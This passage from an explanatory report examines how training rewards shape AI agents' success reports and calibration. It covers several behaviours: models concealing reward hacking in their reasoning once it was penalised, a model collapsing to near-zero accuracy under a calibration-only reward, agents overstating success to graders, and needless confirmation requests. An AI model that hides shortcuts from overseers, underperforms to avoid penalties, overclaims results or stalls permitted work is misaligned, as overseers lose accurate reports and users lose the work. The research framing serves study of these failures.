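| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Correct answers, six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The model became far better calibrated and lost almost no accuracy. The benefit was smaller on other kinds of question, where the usual reward had raised calibration error from 0.40 in the base model to 0.46. Both rewards were used to train the same base model, so this is good evidence that the choice of reward can make a model overconfident.

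Newer research, such as *RL-ARC* (2026), builds on the same idea and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. These methods concern answers to questions. For a success report, an agent could give a separate probability for each claim, such as 99% that the tests pass and 60% that users will no longer see the crash. The grader would still have to check whether each claim was true to calculate the Brier score. The score also doesn't directly address omissions, since an agent gets no penalty for a claim it never makes.

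### Hidden shortcuts, needless caveats and giving up

Penalising a model for misbehaviour can teach it to stop mentioning the misbehaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report on the model, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

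If the 26% rise means that 100 hacks became 126, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This was a small run that wasn't part of any released model, but the comparison makes it fairly clear that the penalty caused the model to leave more hacks unmentioned.

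The result concerns reasoning, not reports to users. But the same incentive applies to reports whenever a grader penalizes an agent for admitting that part of the work is missing and doesn't notice when the agent fails to admit it.

Rewarding honesty can also go wrong if it teaches models to stop trying to answer correctly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B with only the Brier score as its reward. The model answered 0.00% and 0.01% of the questions correctly on two test sets, but its calibration was almost perfect. Always answering wrongly with zero confidence is the easiest way to avoid a penalty under this score. With a reward that also counted correct answers, the same model got 63% and 42% right.

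Even the combined reward gives an agent less reason to persist with hard tasks. An agent that honestly reports its probability p of being right receives an average reward of p². If more work would raise its chance from 10% to 20%, it gains only 0.03, compared with 0.10 under a reward for correctness alone. A penalty of 0.05 for the extra time would make giving up the better choice under the combined reward. Damani and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy, but they trained on questions, not on long tasks where an agent can decide to stop.

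OpenAI's results suggest that models can admit ignorance much more often while answering almost as many questions correctly. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer about half. However, OpenAI used several methods to reduce hallucinations, so these results don't isolate the effect of rewarding admissions of ignorance.

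Needless caveats are harder to find in published results. OpenAI's tests with missing images and impossible coding tasks can't reveal them, because those tests include no finished jobs that a model could wrongly report as incomplete. The closest thing OpenAI tracks may be "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists as a habit of GPT-5.1 Thinking. A model that keeps asking for permission might be too cautious, or it might be putting off the work. OpenAI doesn't link the habit to its training on impossible tasks.

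### What a remedy can show about the cause

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If models imitate human overstatement, developers should change the training text. If raters reward confidence, they should see the log of what the model did, and if graders accept false claims, they should check those claims. But a remedy can work without removing the cause. After OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting failure, the model made fewer false claims. That result would be just as likely if the model had first learned to make such claims from human writing. OpenAI names both deceptive text in the training data and fallible graders as possible sources.

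Removing a suspected cause of overstatement from training is a better test than adding something to counteract it. If a developer filtered overstated human reports from the pretraining text, kept everything else the same and got more honest agents, those reports must have contributed. Adding candid reports could produce the same improvement even if the habit came from the rewards. Likewise, a developer could test whether a grader that accepts false claims contributes by replacing it with one that doesn't, but not by adding a bonus for admitting failure. To test whether human raters contribute because they can't check the work, the developer could let them check it, without telling them to prefer cautious reports.

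A remedy's failure is informative only if the remedy changed the training as intended. If filtering had no effect, the filter might have missed most of the spin, or the reports it left might have been enough to teach models to overstate success. GPT-5.6 may have done poorly on OverclaimBench only because OpenAI's impossible tasks didn't resemble long reviews.

Experiments provide better evidence that rewards can cause models to overstate success than that human text can. Google's accidental penalty made a model less open about its shortcuts, and replacing correctness-only rewards with a Brier penalty made another model less overconfident. Neither experiment changed the pretraining text, and no comparable experiment has removed human overstatement from it.

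Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from pretraining combined with training on example answers, not from reinforcement learning. The researchers were surprised by this and warn against applying it to other companies' models. They also didn't look at success reports. If Gemini's success reports follow the same pattern, better example answers might do more to make them accurate than a better grader would. That wouldn't show that human overstatement was to blame, because the fault could lie in the example answers, many of which other models now write.
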